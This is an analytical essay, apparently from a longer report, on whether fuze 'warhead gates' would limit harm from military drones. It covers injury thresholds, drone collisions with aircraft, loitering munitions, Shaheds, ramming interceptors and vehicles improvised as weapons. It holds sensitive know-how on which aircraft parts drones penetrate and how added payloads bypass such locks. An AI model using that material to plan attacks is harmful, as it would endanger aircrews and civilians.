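American rules limit how severely a drone flown over people may injure someone. The FAA requires a Category 2 drone to cause less severe injury than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) of kinetic energy on impact. For Category 3, eCFR's *§ 107.130 Category 3 operations* sets the figure at 25 foot-pounds (34 joules). Drones in either category must not have exposed rotating parts that would cut skin. The final rule in the Federal Register (2021) compares this requirement to one for car windows, because facial cuts can be medically minor but still disfiguring.

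These limits apply to the injury, not to the drone's own kinetic energy. At top speed, the Phantom 2 has more than three times the Category 3 figure, but a plastic drone that bends and breaks transfers less of its energy to a skull than a rigid object would. Arterburn and colleagues consider transferred energy hard to measure directly. A practical alternative, based on their tests, is to hit a dummy with a wooden block at the specified energy and compare the readings with those from a drone.

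At 11 foot-pounds, the block produced a head injury score of about 587, below the American car-safety limit of 700. At 25 foot-pounds, the score was about 1,333. In car data, a score of 1,170 corresponds to a 30 percent chance of serious head injury, so by that measure the Category 3 limit permits a dangerous impact. The cadaver results suggest that the car data overstate the risk from drones. But the dummy's head accelerated about 40 percent less than the cadavers' heads in matched tests, so dummy readings may understate how hard a person's head is hit.

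A government could use similar limits to decide whether a military drone is harmless enough to need only a warhead gate. The civilian limits are too lenient to adopt directly, because they rely on collisions being rare. A 30 percent chance that a collision causes serious injury may be acceptable if a drone falls on someone once in a million flights, but it is much harder to accept if someone is steering the drone at people, because a collision is then far more likely.

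### Small drones hitting aircraft

When a drone collides with a crewed aircraft, the aircraft supplies most of the speed. Werfelman explains that ASSURE chose 250 knots for its main airliner collisions by adding the speed of an oncoming drone to the 208 knots an aircraft might fly near an airport. At 250 knots (129 meters per second), a 1.2-kilogram quadcopter has about 10,000 joules of kinetic energy relative to the airliner, about 73 times what it would have when hitting a stationary person at 15 meters per second.

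Gomez and colleagues describe more than 140 computer simulations of drones weighing 1.2 and 1.8 kilograms hitting an airliner and a business jet. They built the models from laboratory tests of materials, motors and batteries, and graded the damage from Level 1 (little or none) to Level 4 (the drone penetrates the aircraft and damages its main structure). At 250 knots, the quadcopter caused Level 4 damage to the horizontal tail of both aircraft. Damage reached Level 3 on the airliner's wing and Level 2 on its windshield. At the lowest landing speeds, neither drone caused more than Level 2 damage.

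In these simulations, a drone always did at least as much damage as a bird of the same weight, and often more. A 1.2-kilogram bird caused Level 2 damage to the airliner's tail, while the quadcopter caused Level 4. Drones can do more damage because their hard parts, such as motors, concentrate the load that a bird's soft body would spread. In separate simulations, ASSURE found that the air moving around a large aircraft would not push a small drone away from its point of impact. Werfelman notes that the airliner study measured damage but did not assess whether the aircraft could still land safely.

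Gregg describes a 2018 test in which University of Dayton researchers fired a Phantom 2 drone at 238 miles per hour into the wing of a Mooney M20, a light aircraft. The drone tore open the front edge of the wing and damaged the main spar, the beam that carries most of the load. A gel "bird" of similar weight did more visible damage to the front edge but did not damage the spar.

DJI demanded that the university withdraw the video. It argued that the test speed exceeded the combined top speeds of the two aircraft, that a Mooney would fly at only 81 to 101 miles per hour at the heights where drones usually operate, and that the university had published neither its methods nor its data. The first complaint is correct but minor, because DJI's figures give a combined top speed of 233.5 miles per hour, only 2 percent below the test speed. The second is much stronger, because a head-on collision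 at those heights, with the drone's speed included, would have 23 to 32 percent of the energy in the test.

The Dayton researchers, however, meant the wing to stand in for an airliner's and the speed to represent an airliner on approach. The speed is reasonable for that scenario, but the wing is a questionable substitute. Damage to a spar would count as Level 4, whereas the simulated airliner wings suffered no more than Level 3 even at a higher speed. One successful shot at a light aircraft shows that a small drone can damage a spar, but it is little evidence about airliners.

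DJI's argument also concerns accidents. It relies partly on altitude limits built into the drones, which are themselves restrictions on movement. An army assessing its own fleet could not count on such limits if the person misusing the drones also controlled the software.

Helicopters are more vulnerable. The UK Department for Transport commissioned a study with the country's military aviation regulator and the main pilots' union. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, researchers used a gas gun to fire drone components at a helicopter windscreen not certified against bird strikes, and every class of drone tested penetrated it well below normal cruising speed. Communications of the ACM reports that parts from a four-kilogram quadcopter severely damaged an airliner windscreen at higher speeds. Some drone makers and users objected that loose parts would not behave like an intact drone.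 The Dayton test avoided that problem by firing an intact drone.

ASSURE's *Determine the Collision Severity of small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024) extends the evidence to heavier drones. Its researchers took apart a Robinson R44, a common light helicopter, to build a computer model, then simulated 135 impacts by drones weighing 2.7 to 55 pounds (1.2 to 25 kilograms). The windshield was the weakest part studied. Every drone caused Level 4 damage to it at 94 knots or above, and three of the eight did so at 39 knots, the impact speed used to represent a hovering helicopter. The study's overall conclusion that drones under 10 pounds cause less severe damage is therefore somewhat misleading for the people behind the windshield. The simulated damage resembled damage from real accidental collisions, but the researchers aligned each drone's center of mass or hardest parts with the target, so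 most real collisions should be milder.

Engines may also be vulnerable. ASSURE (2021) checked its computer models by feeding a drone into a working CFM56-7B, a jet engine used on airliners. In July 2025, the engineering society ASME reported on simulations by researchers from the same program, in which a drone's motor, camera or battery could crack a fan blade or break it off.

Other recent work covers damage other than holes in the airframe. May and Strohbach (2025) warn that a collision could compromise the stealth of a modern fighter aircraft, so a drone might do expensive military damage without bringing the fighter down. Kambur and Acar (2026), in *Numerical Assessment of Drone and Bird Strike Severity Investigation*, simulate the shock that reaches a helicopter's display panels, which the crew need to fly. They also note earlier findings that drones usually do more damage than birds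 at equal kinetic energy.

### How much harm a warhead gate removes from each vehicle

A warhead gate removes nearly all the harm that a quadcopter of about a kilogram can do to people on the ground. The remaining injuries are mostly cuts and concussions, with an occasional fracture, and each drone has to hit someone accurately to cause them. The invented scale used earlier, on which ramming scored 2 and a detonation in a crowd scored 100, probably exaggerates the danger from a drone this small. A large fleet could still do substantial damage. If 10,000 such drones each hit a different person in the head, and the cadaver results held, about 300 people would have fractured skulls. The gate protects aircraft in flight less well, because a quadcopter with its warhead locked could still bring down a light helicopter.

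A gate also removes nearly all the harm from a slow one-way attack drone or a drone boat with a large warhead. In the example above, the explosive accounts for more than 99.8 percent of the one-way drone's combined explosive and kinetic energy. A direct hit from a 200-kilogram aircraft would probably still kill a person, and its fuel might start a fire, but the aircraft would no longer threaten everyone nearby. A boat with its warhead locked could still run down swimmers or small craft, but it would be much less dangerous to a warship. Both conclusions assume that nobody has added an improvised payload.

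A gate on a ground vehicle's weapons does little to protect pedestrians. Ordinary cars kill people at 20 meters per second, and the vehicle can keep driving after the first collision. The gate still prevents shooting and explosions, which matters if the likely targets are at a distance or behind walls. A warhead gate does nothing on an unarmed supply truck, which may be the heaviest vehicle in the convoy.

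Large and jet-powered aircraft are the hardest to classify. A gate prevents a Reaper from firing as many as eight missiles at separate targets and then returning for more, which greatly reduces the harm it can do over a campaign. The gate does much less to prevent a single attack on an occupied building, because the aircraft could still crash into it carrying more than a ton of fuel, with kinetic energy equivalent to several kilograms of TNT. A faster jet could hit with about twice as much kinetic energy.

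## The combat record of drones built to hit their targets

Armies in recent wars have used thousands of drones that attack by flying into their targets, and the results offer a rough check on the calculations of what a locked warhead prevents. The check is to ask, for each kind of weapon, what would have happened if the fuze had stayed locked. No army seems to have published such a comparison. Governments also ordered almost all of these attacks, so the record is evidence about physical effects but provides little evidence about whether a gate would restrain a disloyal commander.

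### Loitering munitions

People using a loitering munition can have four chances to decide whether to attack: at launch, when it has found a target, at the start of the dive, and in the last seconds, when they may still call it off. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) studied how much of this control people retain, cataloging 24 models that at least 16 states have acquired.

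Manufacturers say most of these models need an operator's approval for every strike. The operator watches through a two-way datalink and can abort the strike if conditions change. The best-known exception is the Israeli Harpy, which searches for enemy radars and can attack them without anyone's approval after launch. It is unclear whether any army has used the Harpy or similar weapons this way.

The evidence comes largely from manufacturers, whose descriptions can change. STM, a Turkish company, once advertised its Kargu-2 as having both autonomous and manual modes. In March 2021, a UN panel reported that forces on the Libyan government's side had used the Kargu-2 a year earlier to attack militias without human supervision. STM replied that the operator fully performs every mission. Neither the advertisement nor the denial is good evidence of what happened in Libya. *Loitering munitions*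 (Bode and Watts, 2023) concludes that some models appear to have a dormant ability to attack on their own. The head of AeroVironment, which makes the American Switchblade, has said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today".

This uncertainty is a reason to put a gate on the fuze. If approval is only a step in the targeting software, an update or a change of mode could remove it. With a separate gate, the munition might still choose a target and dive without permission, but its fuze could not set off the warhead.

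The keyholders would have to sign either before launch or during flight. Anti-personnel models can fly for between 15 minutes and six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometers, which cover areas of about 79 to 7,850 square kilometers. Bode and Watts point out that nobody knows the precise target at launch. Keyholders who sign before then can approve an area and a period, but the operator still chooses the target. To approve the target itself, they would have to sign while the aircraft circles, and the order would have to get through any jamming.

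Aborting an attack also requires diverting the aircraft, which a fuze gate does not do. Suppose a munition begins its dive 500 meters from the target at 50 meters per second, and five seconds later the operator sees a child. Withdrawing permission would disable the fuze, but the aircraft would still reach the target five seconds later unless someone steered it away.

A loitering munition whose fuze stayed locked would hit its target without exploding. The Kargu-2 weighs about seven kilograms, so it might kill a person it struck squarely, but it would probably leave everyone else nearby unhurt. That would be a large reduction in harm, especially since 14 of the 24 models had anti-personnel roles and manufacturers advertised 18 for use in populated areas. A small munition with a locked fuze would do almost nothing to a tank. The Harpy might still disable a radar, because it weighs more than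 100 kilograms and antennas are fragile.

### Shahed and Geran drones

The Shahed is an Iranian-designed one-way attack drone that Russia builds as the Geran. The launch crew sets the target's position in advance, and with the original version, no one made any further decisions after launch. C-UAS Hub quotes a Ukrainian air defense commander describing the first one to reach Kyiv, in September 2022, as "a primitive drone flying by coordinates" with a 40-kilogram warhead. According to Euromaidan Press' *US Army is deploying $3,000 drones to shoot down Shaheds* (2026), Shaheds typically navigate with an inertial system, which calculates the drone's position from its own movements, and correct that position with satellite signals.

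Without a radio link, nobody can confirm the target, redirect the drone or call it back after launch. A drone flying at 200 kilometers per hour takes two hours to reach a target 400 kilometers away, and a warehouse that was empty at launch may be full of workers by then. A gate on such a drone could check a signed order before takeoff and keep the fuze locked outside a set time and area. Several keyholders could share the launch decision, but they could make no further decisions after takeoff.

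Some newer Shaheds let people make decisions after launch. DroneXL (2026) reported in January that Shaheds linked to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, had hit a moving Ukrainian train, which fixed coordinates would not have allowed. The Institute for the Study of War describes a wider campaign in early 2026 against civilian vehicles and railways, mostly with drones that used Starlink or passed signals to one another. In early February, SpaceX cut off terminals that Ukraine had not registered. Russia used these links to hit moving targets, though they would also make it possible for an operator to approve a strike late in the flight or recall the drone.

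Russia launched 5,131 Shahed-type drones against Ukraine in December 2025, according to Anokhin (2026) in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. It has since moved quickly to jet-powered drones. Ukrainian air force figures in NV's *Wild Hornets’ Sting S hits jet-powered Gerans as company plans mass production* show launches of these rising from 350 in June 2026 to 3,500 a month by September.

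Locked fuzes would have prevented most of the damage from these drones. In the earlier calculation for a drone of about this size, the explosive held over 800 times the drone's kinetic energy. At 500 kilometers per hour, which the jet versions can reach, the explosive would still hold about 100 times as much.

Russia's use of both decoys and armed drones also suggests that a bare airframe doesn't do much damage on impact, since otherwise Russia would have less reason to pay for warheads. About 2,070 of the drones in Anokhin's count were decoys. Tim De Zitter, a Belgian defense analyst, thinks decoys and other cheap variants play a growing role in exhausting Ukraine's supply of interceptors. The comparison is rough, because common decoys are lighter than real Shaheds and some carry small charges.

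The objection that a vehicle can still ram its target therefore applies to the Shahed, but it is fairly weak. A Shahed with a locked fuze could break through a roof, start a fuel fire and leave a live warhead in someone's home, but it would be far less likely to destroy several apartments at once. A hard impact or a fire might also set off the explosive without the fuze, as the impact did in two of the bombs at Palomares.

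### Explosive drone boats

Explosive drone boats resemble the Shahed in this respect, except that a person usually steers them all the way to the target. In February 2024, Ukrainian operators guided Magura V5 boats by video and sank the Russian missile corvette *Ivanovets* in the Black Sea. Each boat weighs about a ton, and roughly a third of that can be payload.

Ukraine's footage shows several boats hitting the ship in turn, followed by large explosions, which is good evidence that the explosive sank it. We can only guess what damage the boats would have done with their fuzes locked. They might have dented the hull or torn a small hole in it, which warships have watertight compartments to survive.

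### Missiles and bombs without explosive

A few munitions are designed to destroy by impact alone. The American R9X, a variant of the Hellfire missile, has blades instead of an explosive warhead. Journalists revealed it in 2019, and the United States has used it to kill individual militants while sparing people nearby. A laser-guided bomb filled with concrete can crush a tank without bringing down the house next to it. American aircraft dropped such bombs on Iraqi air defenses in 1999, and France used similar ones against armored vehicles in Libya in 2011.

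A lock on the fuze would have made no difference in these attacks, because the weapons didn't have to explode. But an aircraft has to release the missile or bomb, so a lock on the aircraft's weapon mount would have stopped them all.

These munitions show that a heavy or fast object can kill reliably by impact if it arrives very accurately. A concrete bomb that lands ten meters from a tank does not damage it. A 900-kilogram bomb falling at 250 meters per second has about as much kinetic energy as 7 kilograms of TNT releases when it explodes, and few small drones come close to that.

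### Interceptors that ram

An interceptor drone brings down another drone by flying into it. It releases no munition, and some models carry no explosive, so a warhead gate cannot stop them.

The clearest example is the American Bumblebee V2, a small multirotor drone that identifies, tracks and collides with its target, leaving both aircraft inoperable. Scher (2026), in *JIATF-401 acquires advanced kinetic counter-drone system to enhance warfighter lethality*, announced a $5.2 million order with Perennial Autonomy in January. The task force that placed the order followed it in May with a three-year contract worth $500 million, so collision is no longer a marginal method.

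The designers left out the explosive for safety. Scher (2026), in *Rangers assess Bumblebee V2 at Fort Benning for homeland defense*, presents the collision method as suited to protecting bases and infrastructure inside the United States, where a blast might hurt people below. Without an explosive, the drone also lacks the part that a fuze gate would control. Scher, an army officer who writes for the task force, goes too far in saying that the method avoids any risk to lives or property on the ground, because the two damaged aircraft still fall, possibly along with whatever the target was carrying.

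Army Times (2026) describes Perennial's other interceptor, the Merops, as a fixed-wing aircraft with a two-kilogram fragmentation warhead and a top speed of 280 kilometers per hour. TWZ reports that the Merops can destroy a target by hitting it or by detonating close to it.

Ukrainian interceptor drones often carry an explosive charge but don't always need it. SkyFall's P1-SUN has a small one in its tip, but DroneXL, citing The Economist, reports that pilots say impact alone is often enough. UNITED24 Media describes the charge as modular and chosen according to the target.

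News reports can make it hard to tell which interceptors only ram their targets. An Associated Press story in Newsday describes the Sting and the Bullet, two other Ukrainian models, as crashing into enemy drones. But Butterworth-Hayes's catalog on the trade site Unmanned Airspace, from around March 2026, lists a warhead of 0.4 to 0.8 kilograms for the Bullet. The catalog also has two entries for the Bagnet, one describing it as working by direct impact and the other listing a one-kilogram warhead. Both entries could be right, since a drone that has to touch its target can also carry a charge that explodes on contact.

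| Interceptor | Maker's country | Top speed (km/h) | Explosive charge | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumblebee V2 | United States | Not given | None | Scher |
| Merops | United States | 280 | 2 kg | Army Times |
| P1-SUN | Ukraine | 310 to 450, depending on the source | Small, varies with the target | DroneXL, Butterworth-Hayes and Reuters |
| Bullet | Ukraine | 309 | 0.4 to 0.8 kg | Butterworth-Hayes |
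| Zerov-8 | Ukraine | 326 | Up to 0.5 kg | Butterworth-Hayes |
| Bagnet | Ukraine | 250 | 1 kg in one entry | Butterworth-Hayes |
| Sting | Ukraine | 343 | Not given | Butterworth-Hayes |

The speeds are mostly manufacturers' claims and may refer to different versions. Reported speeds for the P1-SUN range from 310 to 450 kilometers per hour, and it would hit with about twice as much energy at the top of that range as at the bottom.

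Russia has ramming interceptors too. Butterworth-Hayes lists the Kinzhal, which homes on heat and destroys its target by direct collision at up to 300 kilometers per hour. In RUSI's *Russian drone skewers Ukrainian aircraft in mid-air* (2026), the airpower analyst Justin Bronk suggests that the main advantage of ramming without a warhead is that operators might be able to recover and reuse the interceptor. If that works, ramming designs may spread because they are cheaper as well as safer.

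### What a locked fuze would change in an interception

A fuze lock would not reduce the Bumblebee's ability to destroy its targets. It would reduce the P1-SUN's ability somewhat, though the pilots' remark suggests that many interceptions would still have succeeded. With its fuze locked, the Merops could not destroy a target it narrowly missed, but a direct hit at 280 kilometers per hour would probably still bring down a Shahed.

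The best evidence would be separate counts of interceptions by impact alone and by explosion, but the published totals don't distinguish between them. SkyFall told Reuters that the P1-SUN had hit more than 5,500 Shaheds by July 2026. Reuters could not immediately verify such claims (Bryan-Low, 2026, *As Russia deploys jet-powered Shaheds, companies turn to faster interceptor drones*). Wild Hornets, which makes the Sting, claims about 14,000 interceptions of Shaheds and Gerberas, a common type of decoy. Both companies are selling interceptors, and Ukraine has its own reasons to publicize success.

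An interceptor's explosive charge can also protect people on the ground. Heiner Philipp, an engineer with a group that supports Ukraine, told CEPA that an interceptor probably needs a payload of a kilogram or more to make a Shahed's warhead explode in the air. If a collision only breaks the Shahed's wing, 50 to 100 kilograms of explosive may fall on whatever is below. If the fuze stays locked because an order arrives late, the interceptor might therefore bring down the Shahed but still cause a disaster on the ground.

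The crew of a P1-SUN already makes separate decisions about the charge and the flight. In *Interceptor Training and Employment*, Bower and Martire (2026), two American soldiers, describe a course they attended in Ukraine. On some missions, students simulated a detonation at a set point. On others, they had to make the aircraft safe and land it, and the course treated returning with a primed explosive as a real danger. An authorization check on the fuze would fit easily into this routine, but it would not stop the pilot from ramming a target.

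### Seconds to decide

Jet engines have shortened the time available for any human decision. sUAS News' *British-Ukrainian interceptor ‘Griffen’ successfully intercepts Russian kamikaze drone* (2026) reports that faster Shaheds have cut the time available to detect, identify and intercept them nearly in half. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports a much steeper drop for Ukraine's mobile fire groups (teams that shoot at drones from the ground), from about a minute to as little as six seconds. An increase in speed from 200 to 500 kilometers per hour would only cut a minute to 24 seconds, so the six-second cases presumably also involve later detection.

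For an interceptor, the final approach can be even shorter. Butterworth-Hayes reports that the Bullet can recognize targets up to 600 meters away. The table shows how long an interceptor would take to close that distance, assuming that both aircraft fly straight at constant speed. The last row uses 700 kilometers per hour. *Ukrainian industry scrambles to field interceptors against Russian jet drones* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian company Grim Tech is aiming for 500 to 700 kilometers per hour.

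| Approach | Closing speed | Time to cover 600 m |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet at 309 km/h, chasing a Shahed at 200 km/h | 109 km/h | 20 seconds |
| Bullet at 309 km/h, meeting a Shahed at 200 km/h head-on | 509 km/h | 4 seconds |
| Bullet at 309 km/h, meeting a jet Shahed at 500 km/h head-on | 809 km/h | 3 seconds |
| Planned interceptor at 700 km/h, chasing a jet Shahed at 500 km/h | 200 km/h | 11 seconds |

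Software is taking over much of this stage. In a demonstration DroneXL (2026) described in June, the P1-SUN marked a target on the pilot's screen and flew itself toward it once the pilot let go of the controls. A Merops engages on its own after the pilot has brought it within sight of the target. Zoria (2026) reports in *A hobby computer, a cheap airframe, and a Russian jet drone* that the software on another Ukrainian interceptor, the Zirka, detects, tracks and homes in on the target while the crew mostly manages the closing speed. But Philipp told CEPA that pilots still fly most interceptors by hand.

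The decision to launch leaves a little more time, but not much. A jet Shahed at 500 kilometers per hour covers 20 kilometers, a typical range for these interceptors, in two minutes and 24 seconds. Scher (2026), in *Joint Interagency Task Force 401, paratroopers test new counter-UAS*, describes American trainees making "split-second decisions" about when to launch. Three of five keyholders could hardly read and sign an order for each target at that pace. They could sign one in advance that let certain interceptors fly over a certain area until morning, and leave each launch to the crew. (US policy on autonomous weapons makes some allowance for defense against attacks this fast.)

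Even the crew's decision may eventually be automated. Oleksiy Honcharuk, a former Ukrainian prime minister who advises a drone brigade, envisions walls of interceptors that launch automatically when radar detects a target. Bower and Martire consider automatic detection and destruction at the push of a button "economically and operationally divorced from reality" for now, because it needs excellent radar, expensive cameras and AI, and weather and surroundings easily disrupt the AI. The Bumblebee is not a counterexample, since it automates only the last part of the process. But an order signed for a whole night would also cover automatic launches, unless the keyholders had ruled them out.

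Once that order is in force, the interceptor can ram the wrong target as easily as the right one. The lightest interceptors are more dangerous to people than most of the drones in the cadaver tests. Russia's Yolka weighs 1.3 kilograms and flies at up to 230 kilometers per hour, which gives it about ten times the energy of the impact that fractured a skull. The German company Tytan's interceptor weighs 5 kilograms and flies slightly faster, which gives it about 45 times the energy of that impact. An interceptor would still have to steer accurately to hit a person, and software trained to recognize Shaheds might not help much with that.

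Crewed aircraft are a more natural target for a drone built to hit things in the air. In simulations, every drone badly damaged a light helicopter's windshield at 174 kilometers per hour, and most interceptors in the table above fly far faster than that. A fuze lock would give the helicopter's crew almost no protection from an interceptor that rams it. Bower and Martire already count identifying friendly forces among the difficult problems for interceptor crews, and those crews are trying to avoid hitting their own side.

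## The record of unarmed vehicles turned into weapons

An authorization check that locks the warhead has no effect on a vehicle built without one. People have used such vehicles as weapons since at least the Second World War, usually by loading them with explosives and sometimes by driving them into a crowd. An improvised payload bypasses the check, but someone has to load it. The known cases vary widely in how much work the vehicle needed.

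### Old bombers as flying bombs

In the summer of 1944, the US Army Air Forces loaded worn-out B-17 bombers with about nine metric tons of explosive each and tried to steer them by radio into fortified German targets. The program was called Operation Aphrodite, and the Navy ran a parallel one called Anvil. The B-17 was already a weapon, but it was designed to drop bombs. These aircraft were meant to carry their explosive into the target, so a lock on their bomb racks would have made no difference.

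Radio control was not good enough for takeoff, so a pilot and a flight engineer flew each bomber to 2,000 feet, handed control to an accompanying aircraft and parachuted out. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Remote Control Bombers* (2010) reports 19 attacks, none of them successful. In most, the control system failed and the bomber crashed, usually into the sea but sometimes in England.

On August 12, 1944, one of the navy's aircraft exploded over Suffolk with its crew still aboard, killing Lieutenants Wilford Willy and Joseph P. Kennedy Jr., a brother of the future president, and injuring more than 50 people on the ground. The navy had added an electronic safety device to the arming system, and ground staff knew of a flaw that could set off the explosive during arming. The navy replied that experts had designed the device and that nobody was to alter it in the field. The cause may never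 be known, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the controls Kennedy operated in preparation for bailing out probably triggered the explosion. An authorization gate would also add a device to a firing circuit, and a badly designed one could kill the people who handle the weapon.

### Hobby drones in Iraq and Syria

Operation Aphrodite required one of the world's largest air forces. By 2016 the Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held Mosul in northern Iraq, was doing something similar on a small scale with quadcopters anyone could buy. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) traces the group's drones and components to at least 16 companies in at least seven countries.

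The first deaths came on October 2, 2016, north of Mosul, when a drone carrying a hidden bomb killed two Kurdish fighters. SBS's *IS drone kills two Kurdish fighters* adds that it wounded two French soldiers. A Kurdish official said the drone blew up when the fighters tried to lift it after a crash, while Le Monde reported that it exploded when it hit the ground. In both accounts, the drone exploded after its flight had ended, so making a drone land when it loses permission to fly does not protect people nearby if it is carrying a bomb.

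The group soon began dropping small munitions from drones. These attacks peaked in spring 2017, at between 60 and more than 100 a month across Iraq and Syria. General Raymond Thomas, who led US special operations forces, recalled a day when 70 drones flew, 12 of them overhead at once, and his side could respond only with small arms. Rassler nevertheless judges that the campaign did not kill a large number of people. Reported sightings fell to seven in September 2017.

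In June 2017, a soldier near Raqqa, in Syria, told French journalists that two or three drones made a total of 15 or 16 attacks in the area each day. If each flight delivered one munition, each drone went back five to eight times a day for someone to reload it. The group therefore could not have run the campaign by remote control alone. The work needed little skill, though. Rassler describes the alterations as simple and cheap, and credits centralized manufacturing for the program's rapid growth.

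### The drone that fell on Zagreb

On the night of March 10, 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, a Tupolev Tu-141 crashed near a student dormitory in Zagreb, Croatia. The Tu-141 is a jet-powered Soviet reconnaissance drone. It weighs about six metric tons at launch, follows a preprogrammed route and normally lands by parachute. This one had crossed Romania and Hungary, both NATO members, before reaching Croatia.

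NATO's secretary general initially said the drone was unarmed. Croatian Prime Minister Andrej Plenković contradicted this, and a government statement quotes him as saying that nobody had known about the bomb on the night of the crash. Hina's *Prosecutor's office* (2022) reports the official finding of April 13, that the drone had carried an aerial bomb and crashed because its main parachute was not fully connected. Investigators found a bomb fuze, 47 pieces of shrapnel and a crater 5.5 meters wide and 1.5 meters deep.

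The investigators found no trace of military or commercial explosive. A bomb of this type normally holds 40 to 46 kilograms of TNT, but the forensic examiner said this one had contained an unconventional high-energy substance that decomposed completely when it exploded. Reuters' *Soviet-era drone that crashed in Croatia carried aerial bomb, experts say* (2022) reports about $86,000 in damage to 96 vehicles and no injuries. The investigators did not say who had sent the drone or whether Zagreb was its target. Ukraine and Russia both denied that the drone was theirs.

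Major Mile Tomić, one of the investigators, said the aircraft was no longer meant for reconnaissance once somebody had put a bomb in it. An arms inspector who went by aircraft type would have classed the Tu-141 as unarmed and would not have looked for an authorization check. NATO's mistake about its payload shows how hard it can be to tell from a distance what a drone is carrying, even after it has crashed in an allied capital.

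A six-ton aircraft is also dangerous with nothing on board. At 700 kilometers per hour, the Tu-141's reported speed over Croatia, its kinetic energy would be about equal to the energy released by 27 kilograms of TNT, more than half that of a standard bomb of this type. The Tu-141 in Zagreb must have had less when it hit the ground, because it had burned fuel and its engine had stopped. But a commander with a fleet of large reconnaissance jets could seriously damage buildings without asking anyone to load a bomb.

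### Light aircraft, supply robots and quadcopters in Ukraine

Ukraine has turned civilian aircraft into long-range weapons. On April 2, 2024, an uncrewed Aeroprakt A-22 flew into a dormitory complex at Yelabuga, more than 1,000 kilometers inside Russia, and exploded. The A-22 is a two-seat light aircraft often used for training. Russia reported 13 people hurt, according to Reuters' *Small uncrewed Ukrainian plane likely used in attack deep inside Russia* (2024). The residents included students who worked at a factory that builds Shahed drones.

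The factory stood a quarter of a mile away and was undamaged. *Assessment of the April 2024 Strike on Alabuga Special Economic Zone* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2024) gives several possible explanations, including that the attackers avoided the factory because of the metal cages over its roofs, or that jamming diverted the aircraft at the last moment. It is also unclear where the aircraft took off, because its normal range of about 1,100 kilometers is too short to reach the site from eastern Ukraine. A similar aircraft apparently attacked the same site a year later, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Alabuga April 2025 Post Attack Analysis and Defensive Site Identification*. The War Zone's *Ukraine Appears To Be Using Light Planes Converted Into Reusable Bomber Drones* (2024) describes images of another light aircraft that seems to have been meant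 to drop its bombs and return.

Nearly all the danger from an A-22 comes from explosives added to it. If the aircraft weighs half a ton and hits at 50 meters per second, its kinetic energy equals the energy in about 150 grams of TNT. A 20-kilogram explosive charge would hold more than 100 times as much. Someone with access only to the controls of an ordinary A-22 could crash it through a roof, but could not produce the explosion at Yelabuga.

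Ground vehicles have since become weapons too. In November 2026, a Ukrainian battalion commander said that troops had turned an old armored personnel carrier into a remote-controlled bomb and driven it into Russian lines. *Ukraine turns old BTR into rolling bomb* (Mukhina, 2026) relies on the commander's account, so it is better evidence that the attack took place than of how much damage it did.

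The number of vehicles that could be used this way is growing fast. Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands, according to Axe (2026) in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports an average of more than 800 supply, evacuation and combat missions a day in August 2026. In the autumn, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots toward Russian positions without any soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them. A gate could have locked those robots' weapons, but many other ground robots have only a cargo bed.

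Needing people to load a payload offers some protection because they can refuse. Supply robots weaken that protection because soldiers routinely load them with crates, some of which hold ammunition. The soldiers have no reason to refuse, and might not learn until later that someone intended to send the robot into a crowd instead of a trench. Packed ammunition is designed to survive rough handling, so a crash would not reliably set it off. A planned explosion would still need someone who knew what the load was for, but that could be just one person at a depot.

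A large quadcopter attack can require many people, even when each aircraft is small. In June 2025, Ukraine hid quadcopters carrying explosives in trucks, brought them close to air bases deep inside Russia and flew them into parked bombers. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the operation used 117 drones and as many operators, after about a year and a half of preparation. Better software could replace most of the operators, but replacing the people who prepared the drones and moved them into place would be harder.

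### Cars and trucks with nothing added

The deadliest vehicle in this record was a rented 19-ton truck with no payload. On July 14, 2016, an attacker drove it along the seafront in Nice, in southern France, and killed 86 people in a holiday crowd. In Berlin that December, another attacker killed a truck driver and drove his truck into a Christmas market. Twelve people died, including the original driver, before the truck's automatic braking stopped it. On January 1, 2025, a man in a rented electric pickup killed 14 people on Bourbon Street in New Orleans.

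These attacks are among the worst of their kind, and many others killed nobody. Still, analysts had reason to consider vehicles deadlier than amateur drones. RANE's *Beyond the Buzz* (2017) argued that a drone attack by a lone sympathizer would probably kill far fewer people than a shooting or a vehicle attack.

The truck in Nice killed so many people because it survived each collision and kept going through a crowd that had little room to escape. Its kinetic energy hardly explains the toll. A ten-metric-ton truck moving at 20 meters per second has about as much kinetic energy as half a kilogram of TNT releases, which is less explosive than a single artillery shell contains.

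Each of these attackers drove the vehicle, so each attack required at least one person willing to kill strangers at close range. A remotely driven truck needs nobody on board, and a self-driving convoy would need nobody at the controls either. If a single person could give orders to 500 heavy supply trucks, mechanics who refused to load explosives could not stop a ramming attack like the one in Nice, but barriers, speed limits or a movement gate might.

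### Two accidental collisions

Unarmed drones have also damaged aircraft by accident. On August 15, 2011, an American RQ-7 Shadow on a surveillance flight collided with a C-130 transport plane over eastern Afghanistan. StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2011) gives the drone's weight as 159 kilograms, compared with 70,000 for a loaded C-130. The impact tore open the front of a wing, bent some of the spars inside and destroyed a propeller. The crew had to shut down an engine but landed safely.

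An air force spokesman called this light damage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *C-130 Collides with Drone in Afghanistan*. That understates it, since the airliner simulations put a collision in the most severe category if it damaged a main spar. The C-130 had three other engines and a large, strong wing, and a smaller aircraft might not have returned.

The military did not publish its investigation, but sUAS News obtained a summary for *Hercules did run down RQ-7B in Afghanistan* (2013). According to the summary, the C-130 had departed from procedure and overtaken the drone at 4,500 feet above the ground, and airspace management was also to blame. If the summary is accurate, the drone was where it was supposed to be, so a movement gate that kept it in its approved area would not have prevented the accident.

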